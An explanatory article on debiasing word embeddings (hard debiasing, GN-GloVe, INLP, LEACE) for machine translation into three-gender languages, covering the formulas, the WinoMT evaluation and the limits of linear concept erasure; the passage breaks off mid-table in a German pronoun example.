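# Debiasing word embeddings for machine translation into languages with three grammatical genders

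## Word vectors, translation models and grammatical gender

Word-embedding debiasing methods remove or even out gender information in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Researchers first developed these methods for English. Several groups have since used them in machine translation systems, hoping that if the embeddings no longer associate "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women, the systems will also stop translating doctors as men and nurses as women. This is difficult for translation into languages such as German, Russian and Czech, which have masculine, feminine and neuter nouns, because a translator into them can seldom leave a person's gender unspecified.

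Take the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", the first example in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024), a study of debiased translation into German, Hebrew and Russian. German has no everyday word for a single doctor that covers both sexes, so the translator has to pick one of these:

- *Die Ärztin bat die Krankenschwester, ihr bei dem Eingriff zu helfen.* (The doctor is a woman.)
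- *Der Arzt bat die Krankenschwester, ihr bei dem Eingriff zu helfen.* (The doctor is a man.)

Only the version with *Ärztin* is right. The doctor is the one who wants help in the procedure, so "her" refers to the doctor. With *Arzt*, the pronoun *ihr* ("her") no longer fits the doctor, and a German reader will take it to mean the nurse or some other woman. The translator must also choose a gender for the nurse, which the English doesn't specify. Both versions use *Krankenschwester*, which means a female nurse, rather than *Krankenpfleger*, a male nurse.

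### Word vectors

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word. Software learns these vectors from large amounts of text, on the principle that words which occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. Training adjusts each vector until it predicts the nearby words well. "Doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "patient" and "hospital", so their vectors are close together. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", the same training encodes that in the vector for "nurse" too.

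The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v* it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Only direction counts, which is why so much of the debiasing literature is about directions in vector space.

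### Inside a translation model

An encoder-decoder model has two halves. The encoder turns the English sentence into a series of vectors, each of which also reflects the surrounding words. The decoder produces the German sentence from left to right, one unit at a time, from the encoder's vectors and the German it has produced so far. Such a model holds word vectors in three places, or embedding tables:

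- the encoder input, with a vector for each unit of English;
- the decoder input, with a vector for each unit of German already produced;
- the decoder output, with a vector for each unit of German that could come next.

At the output, the model compares its current internal vector *h* with the vector *e* of every candidate. The score of candidate *t* is *h* · *e*ₜ, and a function by the name of softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

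p(*t*) = exp(*h* · *e*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*h* · *e*ₛ),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. An edit to the output table therefore changes the odds of German words directly. An edit to the encoder input changes the starting vector for English "doctor", and its effect then has to pass through every later layer of the model. German word order adds a complication. The article comes before the noun, so the choice between *der* and *die* largely settles the choice between *Arzt* and *Ärztin* before either noun comes up.

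Translation models have a fixed vocabulary of subword tokens. Frequent words get their own token, while rarer words are split, so "receptionist" might become "reception" and "ist". Debiasing methods start from lists of whole words, but a split word has no single vector to edit. How often words are split depends on the language. In the models used in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, 83 percent of profession names were single tokens for German, 65 percent for Hebrew and 59 percent for Russian. The study suggests that Russian's share is low because of its rich system of word endings.

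### Grammatical gender and agreement

Corbett's *Number of Genders* defines grammatical gender by agreement, so a language has it only if other words change form according to the class of the noun they depend on. In German, the article shows the class. *Der Löffel* (the spoon) is masculine, *die Gabel* (the fork) feminine and *das Messer* (the knife) neuter. In Russian, past-tense verbs also show the class. Corbett illustrates this with three sentences that differ only in whether a magazine (*žurnal ležal*, masculine), a book (*kniga ležala*, feminine) or a letter (*pis'mo ležalo*, neuter) lay on the table.

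The grammatical gender of nouns for things is mostly arbitrary. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) point out in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* that the word for "flower" is masculine in Italian and feminine in German. They also explain how gender agreement affects word vectors. Italian has two near-synonyms for a journey, masculine *viaggio* and feminine *gita*. Masculine forms such as *lungo* ("long") appear near *viaggio*, while feminine forms such as *lunga* appear near *gita*. Because word vectors are learned from neighboring words, the vectors for the two nouns end up farther apart and closer to those of other nouns of the same gender, for reasons unrelated to the nouns' meaning or to men and women.

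Languages differ in where they mark gender. Audring (2023), in *Gender Systems in Germanic*, notes that German distinguishes gender only in the singular, whereas Icelandic keeps three genders in the plural too. In Czech, a sentence can require a choice of gender even when it contains no noun for a person. A man says "I wanted it" as *já jsem to chtěl*, and a woman says it as *já jsem to chtěla*.

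### Neuter, neutral, unknown and non-binary

Four notions with similar names need keeping apart here.

Neuter is a grammatical class made up mostly of words for things, and it does not mean "of unspecified gender". When Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky adapted an English gender test to Czech in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020), they had to drop the sentences that call for a neutral form, because the Czech neuter does not serve as a form for both sexes. Neuter nouns occasionally appeared in the Czech output in place of words for workers, but these were mistranslations, as when "hairdresser" was translated as the neuter word for "hair salon".

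In the debiasing literature, a gender-neutral word is one whose meaning does not specify a person's gender. "Doctor" and "nurse" are both gender-neutral, even if their vectors are strongly associated with one gender. A gender-neutral noun can still have a grammatical gender. For example, German *die Person* is grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone.

A person's gender is unknown when the text does not reveal it. Měchura (2022), in *A taxonomy of bias-causing ambiguities in machine translation*, contrasts "she is a doctor", where the pronoun indicates the gender, with "I am a doctor", which leaves it unknown. A machine will typically translate "I am a doctor" with the masculine form because that form was the most frequent in its training data. Měchura reserves the word "bias" for a consistent tendency in such unresolvable cases. Most of the experiments on debiased translation use the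 word more broadly and concentrate on sentences like the one about the doctor and the nurse, where the text indicates the gender but the system's translation contradicts it. German writers who want to leave the gender open can merge the masculine and feminine forms, as in *Lehrer:in* for "teacher", but Měchura describes such forms as strongly marked and not to everyone's taste.

Even when a text explicitly states that a person is non-binary, a translator may lack a suitable form. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020) notes that languages with grammatical gender often lack widely accepted conventions for gender-neutral language. Most research has not addressed this problem. Of the studies surveyed in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), about 68 percent represent only men and women, and about 17 percent include non-binary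 people.

### Words for people in three-gender languages

In languages with three genders, the neuter rarely gives the translator a third option for referring to people. According to Audring, nouns for males in the Germanic languages are usually masculine and nouns for females are usually feminine. Kocmi and colleagues report that Polish has no neuter names of professions.

The famous German exception is *das Mädchen*, "the girl", which is neuter because the ending *-chen* forms diminutives, and German diminutives are neuter whatever they denote. Articles and adjectives with *Mädchen* are neuter, but a later pronoun can be feminine to match the word's meaning. Audring notes that feminine agreement is more likely in a personal pronoun than in a relative one. German also applies the neuter to adults. Nübling (2017) argues that neuter words for people break the normal match of gender and sex,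 and that this mismatch serves to belittle. Busley and Nübling give examples of English loans, such as *das Girl* and *das Pin-up*, that are neuter without any diminutive ending and present young women as objects of male desire.

Icelandic, by contrast, uses the neuter plural pronoun *þau* ("they") for a man and a woman together (Friðriksdóttir, 2024, *The GenderQueer Test Suite*). Non-binary Icelanders have widely adopted the pronoun *hán*, which dates from about 2010 and takes neuter adjectives. Speakers almost never use it for a man or a woman. Few job titles are neuter, however. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 394 Icelandic occupation terms, of which 381 were masculine, eight feminine and five neuter. A masculine job title can refer to anyone, and masculine adjectives and pronouns are grammatically correct with it even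 when the person is a woman. Speakers can also use feminine agreement to show that the person is a woman, or neuter agreement for someone non-binary.

This makes Icelandic a poor fit for any test that infers a person's gender from the noun. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe GAMBIT+, a data set meant to contain pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of the occupation. The Icelandic translations for "professor" differ only in an added "Sir" or "Mrs.", because the noun has no feminine form. In other pairs, the language model that wrote the translations invented feminine job titles.

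German, Czech and Polish have no neuter word for "doctor" in ordinary use, so translating it means choosing between two forms, as in Spanish. If the third gender makes debiasing work worse in these languages, the effect would have to come from other words, for instance the thousands of neuter nouns for things and the articles and adjectives that go with them.

### Bias in the vectors and bias in the translations

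Intrinsic bias is bias in the vectors themselves, as when "nurse" and "receptionist" lie close together in one part of the vector space and "doctor" and "CEO" lie close together in another. Extrinsic bias is bias in a system's output, as when a translation system uses a masculine Spanish word for a doctor whom the English text identifies as a woman. Debiasing methods change the vectors, and their inventors mostly tested them by measuring bias there, but users of a translation system see only its output. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* cites earlier work in which the two kinds of bias did not necessarily correlate, so a good result on the vectors is weak evidence that translations will be less biased.

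### WinoMT, BLEU and COMET

Most translation experiments in this field measure extrinsic bias with WinoMT. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced this test set, which combines two English ones, Winogender and WinoBias. Each of its 3,888 sentences mentions two people by job or role and has a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The pronoun refers to a man in 1,822 sentences and a woman in 1,826 (the published table swaps these two totals), and it is gender-neutral in the other 240.

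*Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports 1,584 sentences with a stereotypical pairing of job and gender, 1,584 with an anti-stereotypical pairing and 720 with neither. These labels are based on US Department of Labor statistics.

Scoring needs no human translation of the sentences. The system under test translates them, an alignment program finds the word that corresponds to "physician", and a grammatical analyzer for the target language determines its gender, which is then compared with that of the English pronoun. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples from every system and language. The automatic results matched the speakers' annotations 87 percent of the time on average, close to the 90 percent agreement among the speakers themselves.

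Three numbers come out:

- Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the person keeps the right gender.
- ΔG is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. F1 combines precision *P* (of the people who come out masculine, the share who should) and recall *R* (of the men, the share who come out masculine) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and likewise for women.
- ΔS is the score on stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues compute it from F1 scores, whereas *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) defines it as a difference in accuracy.

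Both gaps should be close to zero, but a small ΔS can mislead. A system that translates everyone as masculine has an accuracy of about 50 percent on the sentences about men and women, in both the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical half, so its ΔS is about zero. Its ΔG is large, however, because F1 is about 67 for men and zero for women. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* warns about this effect in weak systems.

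The original test covers three target languages with three genders (German, Russian and Ukrainian) and five with two (Spanish, French, Italian, Hebrew and Arabic). Kocmi and colleagues added Czech, with 3,418 of the sentences, and Polish, with 3,136. Scores are hard to compare across languages, because the analyzers differ in quality and WinoMT counts a gender it cannot determine as an error. In the systems Kocmi and colleagues tested, the gender was undetermined in under 2 percent of cases for Czech, German and Polish but in about 13 percent for Russian, so the scoring accounts for some of Russian's low accuracy. The sentences are also artificial, and Stanovsky and colleagues concede that a developer could easily tune a system to them.

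Studies of debiasing also report translation quality, because an edit that corrects gender can make the rest of the translation worse. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation, given the source sentence and usually a reference. WinoMT has no reference translations, so researchers compute BLEU on other texts, where a wrong *der Arzt* removes only a few matching sequences. Across the systems Kocmi and colleagues evaluated, BLEU and gender accuracy had a correlation of 0.66, but systems with higher BLEU also tended to have a slightly larger gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (ΔS).

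## How the debiasing methods change word vectors

Four debiasing methods recur in experiments on translation: hard debiasing, GN-GloVe, INLP and LEACE. All four come from work on English, and they differ mainly in what they treat as gender information. Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe use a word's position along a single line between male and female words, while INLP and LEACE include anything that lets a linear classifier predict whether a word leans male or female. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

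### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word vectors trained with word2vec on Google News articles. The difference between two such vectors often captures how the words are related. For example, *man* − *woman* is close to *king* − *queen*, but also to *computer programmer* − *homemaker*.

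The difference *he* − *she* gives a rough scale for gender. The occupations farthest toward "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those farthest toward "he" included maestro, skipper and philosopher. An occupation's position on the scale correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it is.

A single pair is a noisy guide, because words have other uses. "Man" can mean people in general, and it can be a verb, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: *she–he*, *her–his*, *woman–man*, *Mary–John*, *herself–himself*, *daughter–son*, *mother–father*, *gal–guy*, *girl–boy* and *female–male*. If *d*₁ to *d*₁₀ are the differences within the pairs, the gender direction *g* is the vector of length 1 that makes

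(*d*₁ · *g*)² + … + (*d*₁₀ · *g*)²

as large as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It accounted for far more of the variation among the ten differences than any other direction, so Bolukbasi and colleagues treated gender as one line, although their formulas also allow for several dimensions.

The bias of a word *w* is then its projection *w* · *g*. Across 327 occupations, the projections averaged 0.08 in absolute value. Randomly oriented vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so a typical occupation has only a slight bias and the extreme ones stand out.

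### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing edits finished vectors, all of which have length 1. Its first step, neutralizing, removes the gender component from every gender-neutral word and stretches the rest back to length 1:

*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*‖.

The second step, equalizing, applies to pairs such as *he* and *she*, which ought to differ in gender and in nothing else. For a pair *a* and *b*, let *μ* be their average and *ν* = *μ* − (*μ* · *g*)*g* the part of the average that has no gender component. The new vectors are

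*a*′ = *ν* + √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g* and *b*′ = *ν* − √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g*,

where *a* is the word farther along *g*. The two words are now mirror images, so every neutralized word is equally close to both.

A made-up example with three-dimensional vectors shows why hard debiasing needs both steps. Suppose the gender direction is *g* = (1, 0, 0), and a positive first entry in a word's vector means the word leans male.

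| | he | she | nurse | cos(nurse, he) | cos(nurse, she) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | −0.10 | 0.87 |
| After neutralizing | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| After equalizing | (0.71, 0, 0.7) | (−0.71, 0, 0.7) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Neutralizing sets the first entry of "nurse" to zero, but "nurse" is still closer to "she" than to "he" because the third entry of "she" is larger. Equalizing sets the third entry of both pronouns to their average, 0.7, which makes "nurse" equally close to both.

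Bolukbasi and colleagues used the real vectors to generate 150 word pairs analogous to *she–he* and had crowd workers judge them. The edit reduced the share that most workers considered stereotyped from 19 to 6 percent. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

Equalizing also removes useful differences between words. A language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but equalizing the two nouns removes the distinction it needs to do so. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a softer version that balances reducing bias against preserving the original vectors, but it removed less bias.

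### GN-GloVe

Hard debiasing requires a way to identify gender-neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a classifier to sort most of the vocabulary, but its F-score in cross-validation was only 0.63. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) objected that such errors carry over into the debiased vectors. They also objected to deleting gender information, since it is sometimes needed in medicine and social science. Their method, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors with separate dimensions for gender.

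Each vector has two parts, *w* = [*w*⁽ᵃ⁾; *w*⁽ᵍ⁾]. The part *w*⁽ᵍ⁾ is reserved for gender and consists of a single entry in their experiments. The remaining entries, *w*⁽ᵃ⁾, should be free of it. Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

*J* = *J*_G + *λ*_d *J*_D + *λ*_e *J*_E.

*J*_G is the loss of the ordinary GloVe method, which fits the vectors to counts of how often words occur together:

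*J*_G = Σᵢⱼ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) (*w*ᵢ · *w̃*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *b̃*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)².

Here *X*ᵢⱼ is the number of times word *j* appears near word *i*, and *f* limits the influence of very frequent pairs. Each word has a second vector *w̃*, used when it appears as a neighbor. The constants *b* and *b̃* are learned.

*J*_D pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition apart in the reserved entry:

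*J*_D = −|Σ_male *w*⁽ᵍ⁾ − Σ_female *w*⁽ᵍ⁾|.

The loss falls as the gap grows, but training keeps every entry between −1 and 1, which limits the gap. A variant pulls the male words toward 1 and the female words toward −1.

*J*_E keeps gender out of the other entries of neutral words:

*J*_E = Σ_neutral (*v* · *w*⁽ᵃ⁾)²,

where *v* is the average difference between male and female words in a list of pairs. Because *v* shifts as the vectors change, the program recalculates it at the start of each pass through the data. Zhao and colleagues set both weights, *λ*_d and *λ*_e, to 0.8 and trained on the English Wikipedia.

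GN-GloVe removed less bias than hard debiasing, as measured by the average projection of occupation words on *he–she*. The average was 0.080 for plain GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for hard-debiased GloVe. But GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing real gender pairs, such as *waiter–waitress*, from stereotyped ones, such as *doctor–nurse*. Zhao and colleagues used the vectors to choose the best analogy to *he–she* from four word pairs. The choice was the real gender pair 97.7 percent of the time with GN-GloVe, 84.1 percent with hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2 percent with plain GloVe. On 40 items built from two gender pairs not used in training, the figures were 75, 25 and 57.5 percent, respectively.

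Debiasing the vectors reduced bias in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With plain GloVe, the program's F1 score was 30.2 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap fell to 15.7 points with hard debiasing, and to 16.1 with GN-GloVe after its gender entry was removed.

GN-GloVe is less flexible than hard debiasing because it is a method for training word vectors. It cannot debias the embedding table of a translation model that has already been trained, so the model has to start from GN-GloVe vectors.

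### The clustering objection

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that both methods mostly hide the bias. They reasoned that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were, because the gender direction is only one of about 300. Suppose the invented example also contained "receptionist", at (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Its cosine similarity to "nurse" is 0.97 before neutralizing and 0.96 after. Neither word leans toward "she" any longer, but they are still close to each other and to other jobs that the original vectors associated with women.

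To measure this, Gonen and Goldberg removed inherently gendered words such as "mother" and took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning of the remaining words, as ranked by the vectors before debiasing. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the debiased vectors into two groups without using the original leanings. The groups matched those leanings with 92.5 percent accuracy for hard-debiased vectors, where chance is 50 percent, down from 99.9 percent before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 85.6 percent.

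A second test used 5,000 words, half of them originally male-leaning and half female-leaning. A support vector machine (SVM) with a kernel that allows curved boundaries was trained on 1,000 of the words and then predicted the original leaning of the other 4,000. It was correct 88.9 percent of the time for hard-debiased vectors and 96.5 percent for GN-GloVe, compared with a little over 98 percent for both before debiasing.

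Part of this result reflects topic rather than stereotype. The most female-leaning words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the most male-leaning ones "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". An algorithm that only separated sport from clothing and motherhood would classify such words well. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. Yet software that uses the vectors cannot distinguish topic from stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé-screening program that could learn from some female-leaning words to mark down others, without using "he" or "she".

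### INLP

Gonen and Goldberg were also among the authors of the first substantial reply. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, kept the idea of removing directions but let a classifier find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, is a loop:

1. Label a set of words as male-leaning, female-leaning or neutral.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. With only two labels, it amounts to one weight vector *c*.
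3. Remove the component along *c* from every word: *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *c*)*c* / (*c* · *c*). This projects the words onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which *c* · *x* = 0, so the classifier is now useless.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected words, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the projections combine into a single matrix that anyone can apply to other words.

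Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, with 7,500 words for each of the three labels. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, about chance. The words also stopped clustering by gender, with a measure of overlap between clusters and gender labels falling from 100 to 0.31 percent. Removing learned directions worked better than removing hand-picked ones. The classifier's accuracy was 54.4 percent after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7 percent after removing ten directions defined by pairs such as *woman–man*.

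One of Gonen and Goldberg's findings still held after INLP. They had measured a profession's bias by the share of male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbors. The correlation between this measure and the professions' original bias fell from 0.85 before INLP to 0.73 after it.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes R-LACE, which removes all linear gender information from GloVe vectors with a single well-chosen direction, although Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier concluded that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports much the same for a projection based on the group averages, which protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. According to *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026), the number of rounds is not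 a stable property of the data, because it can change when the same information is expressed in different coordinates. INLP needs many rounds because the direction that best separates two groups is usually not the line between their averages. Removing that direction leaves some difference between the averages, which the next classifier finds.

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a linear classifier has nothing left to use. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

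- no linear classifier predicts the label better than a constant guess;
- every class has the same average vector;
- every entry of the vectors has zero covariance with the labels.

"Better" here means a lower average loss, where the loss is convex, like the one logistic regression minimizes. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss on the class's average vector. If all classes share one average vector, the classifier can therefore do no better than if every word had that vector, in which case it would make the same prediction for every word.

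Many edits satisfy the conditions. Setting every vector to zero would do. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the linear edit that satisfies them with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺ *P* *W* (*x* − *m*).

Here *m* is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* "whitens" the data, which means it rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. *P* keeps only the part of the whitened vector that varies with the label, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from *x* removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula uses only averages and covariances, so it needs no training loop.

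With two classes the formula becomes easier to read. Let *δ* be the difference between the male and female averages and *Σ* the covariance matrix of the vectors, assumed invertible. Then

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *m*)] / [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*].

Every word vector moves parallel to the line between the two averages, by an amount that depends on a weighted sum of its entries. The weights are proportional to those that best predict the label by least squares. Erasing a two-valued label therefore removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes. However, the formula treats "nurse" and "she" the same way. Anyone applying it to a translation model has to decide whether to exempt the pronouns, since the model needs them to choose between *Ärztin* and *Arzt*.

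Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. Logistic regression could no longer recover the subject's gender from the edited vectors, while accuracy in predicting the subject's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between men and women in how often their profession was predicted correctly shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when the profession classifier was retrained on the edited vectors. A system that keeps learning after the edit can apparently regain much of the bias.

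The guarantee has limits even for linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that such a guarantee holds over a whole data set, so gender may still be recoverable within part of it, for example among nurses only. The guarantee also covers only convex losses, not every possible score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score may still rank their members better than chance.

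### What non-linear classifiers still recover

Suppose the edited vectors have only one entry, with two male-leaning words at −2 and 2 and two female-leaning words at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would leave these words unchanged. Logistic regression learns nothing from them, but a classifier that squares the entry separates the two groups perfectly.

Real vectors contain a lot of information of this sort. Before debiasing, classifiers reached 98 to 100 percent accuracy in telling male-leaning from female-leaning words. Non-linear classifiers trained on the debiased vectors did almost as well:

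| Method | Non-linear classifier | Accuracy after debiasing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | SVM with curved boundary | 88.9% | Gonen and Goldberg |
| GN-GloVe | SVM with curved boundary | 96.5% | Gonen and Goldberg |
| INLP, 35 rounds | small neural network | 85.0% | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| R-LACE, one direction | small neural network or SVM | above 90% | *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* |

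*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports a figure of 96.3 percent for LEACE, measured with a neural network on GloVe vectors. When the network had to choose between male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral, it was right 81.1 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. The studies used different words and classifiers, so small differences between the figures mean little. It is unsurprising that LEACE leaves so much gender information behind, because it aims to change the vectors as little as possible. On average, 94 percent of a word's neighbors stayed the same.

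A classifier's failure to detect gender is also weaker evidence than its success. In the INLP experiment, the type of SVM Gonen and Goldberg used fell to chance, while the small neural network still reached 85 percent on the same vectors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that in some earlier apparent successes at non-linear erasure, the information was still there but the classifiers were hard to train.

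It is debatable whether the information left after linear erasure affects translation. A translation model's layers are non-linear, and the LEACE guarantee does not prevent them from using that information. But Belrose and colleagues cite research suggesting that neural networks mostly store features along linear directions, in which case linear erasure may be enough in practice. Also, a classifier's success in recovering the information does not prove that a translation model uses it.

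Methods for non-linear erasure exist, but they can damage the vectors more. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) hid gender from one family of non-linear classifiers, but other families could still recover it. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from GloVe vectors to 51.8 percent. To do this, it cut the vectors from 300 dimensions to 125, and the correlation of their word similarities with human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, did better on English biographies. They trained one network to compress BERT's vectors and another to rebuild them from the compressed version plus the gender label, with a penalty on any gender information in the compressed version. Gender accuracy dropped to about 56 percent, roughly chance for that data set, while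 profession accuracy stayed at about 74 percent. Their guarantee holds only if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed vectors are fully independent of gender, which real training does not ensure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no one can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

### Assumptions carried over from English

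Bolukbasi and colleagues left languages with grammatical gender to future work, but Zhao and colleagues wrote that GN-GloVe would work in any language that has a list of gendered seed words. A literature review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), considered it unclear whether either method extends that far. A third gender changes the formulas, but even with two genders, the methods depend on features of English that many other languages lack.

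Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both need a list of neutral words. English has few gendered words, so it is easiest to list those and treat the rest as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for terms such as "female" and "husband", picked out 218 clearly gendered words by hand, and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full vocabulary. They concede that the choice is partly subjective. For example, "nursing" is neutral when it means the profession but not when it means breastfeeding. German has many gendered words, since most occupations have a masculine and a feminine form. Whether *Arzt* is one of them is debatable, because it means a male doctor but many speakers also use it for doctors in general.

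All four methods also depend on male-female pairs, though INLP and LEACE do so indirectly. Both can work with any labels, but in the experiments on GloVe vectors, the researchers labelled each word by its projection on a gender direction derived from such pairs. Poor pairs therefore lead to poor labels. In German, for example, the counterpart of *he–she* is *er–sie*, but *sie* also means "they" or, with a capital letter, the polite "you".

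Finally, the methods assume that each word has its own vector, but a translation model splits some words into subword tokens. In an experiment on parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues gave each token the label of the whole word. This can work inside BERT, where a token has a different vector in every sentence. But an embedding table has only one vector for "ist", so an edit meant for "receptionist" would also change "machinist" and "economist" if the model splits them the same way.

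## What a third gender changes in the mathematics

Hard debiasing, GN-GloVe, INLP and LEACE all start from a contrast between male and female words. German, Russian and Czech also have neuter nouns, and a simple geometric argument shows that methods built for two classes will miss part of the gender information in such languages. It is doubtful whether the missing part matters when translating words for people.

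### A line for two classes, a plane for three

With two genders, removing one direction can make the average masculine and feminine noun vectors equal, however many dimensions the vectors have, because two points always lie on one line. Neuter nouns add a third average, and the three points usually form a triangle, so making them equal requires removing two directions. For *k* classes, it requires removing at most *k* − 1 directions.

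Here is an invented example with only two dimensions. Suppose the averages are

- masculine: (1, 0),
- feminine: (−1, 0),
- neuter: (0, 1).

Suppose word vectors have two entries, the masculine and feminine averages lie on the first axis, and the neuter average is (0, 1). A gender direction estimated from male-female pairs would be the first axis. Setting the first entry to zero moves the masculine and feminine averages to (0, 0) but leaves the neuter average at (0, 1). A linear classifier can then no longer tell masculine nouns from feminine ones, but it can still identify neuter nouns. LEACE has the same result if its labels cover only masculine and feminine nouns, because it then moves every vector parallel to the first axis and leaves the second entry unchanged.

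The effect of deleting the first entry depends on where the neuter average lies. If it is at (0.2, 0), on the line between the masculine and feminine averages, the deletion would make all three averages identical. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes research on language models that favors a different arrangement, in which the three averages form a triangle. In that research, a two-way contrast such as male–female corresponds to a direction, while a category with several members corresponds to a shape with the members at its corners.

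Polish word vectors give some direct evidence of how the three genders are arranged. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) reports that a classifier identified the gender of Polish word forms with 87 percent accuracy, and was just as accurate on the neuter forms alone. This does not prove that the averages form a triangle, since a classifier can also learn to recognize the middle of three classes on a line. But if the neuter were in the middle, most of the errors should involve it, and the classifier mostly confused masculine and feminine forms with each other. The errors would still fit a line with the masculine in the middle. Some of the signal also comes from word type, because Polish gerunds are all neuter.

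### Equalizing *er*, *sie* and *es*

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their equalizing formula for word sets of any size, so a user could apply it to the German pronouns *er* ("he"), *sie* ("she") and *es* ("it"). With a single gender direction *g*, each word's new vector is

*w*′ = *ν* + √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) · [(*p* − *p̄*) / |*p* − *p̄*|] · *g*,

where *p* is the word's projection on *g*, *p̄* is the average projection of the three words, and *ν* is their average vector without its gender component. The fraction in square brackets is 1 for a word above the average and −1 for a word below it, so the formula has only two possible results. With three words, at least two must end up the same. The projections in this table are invented:

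| | *er* | *sie* | *es* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection *p* | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Deviation from the average, 0.067 | 0.533 | −0.567 | 0.033 |
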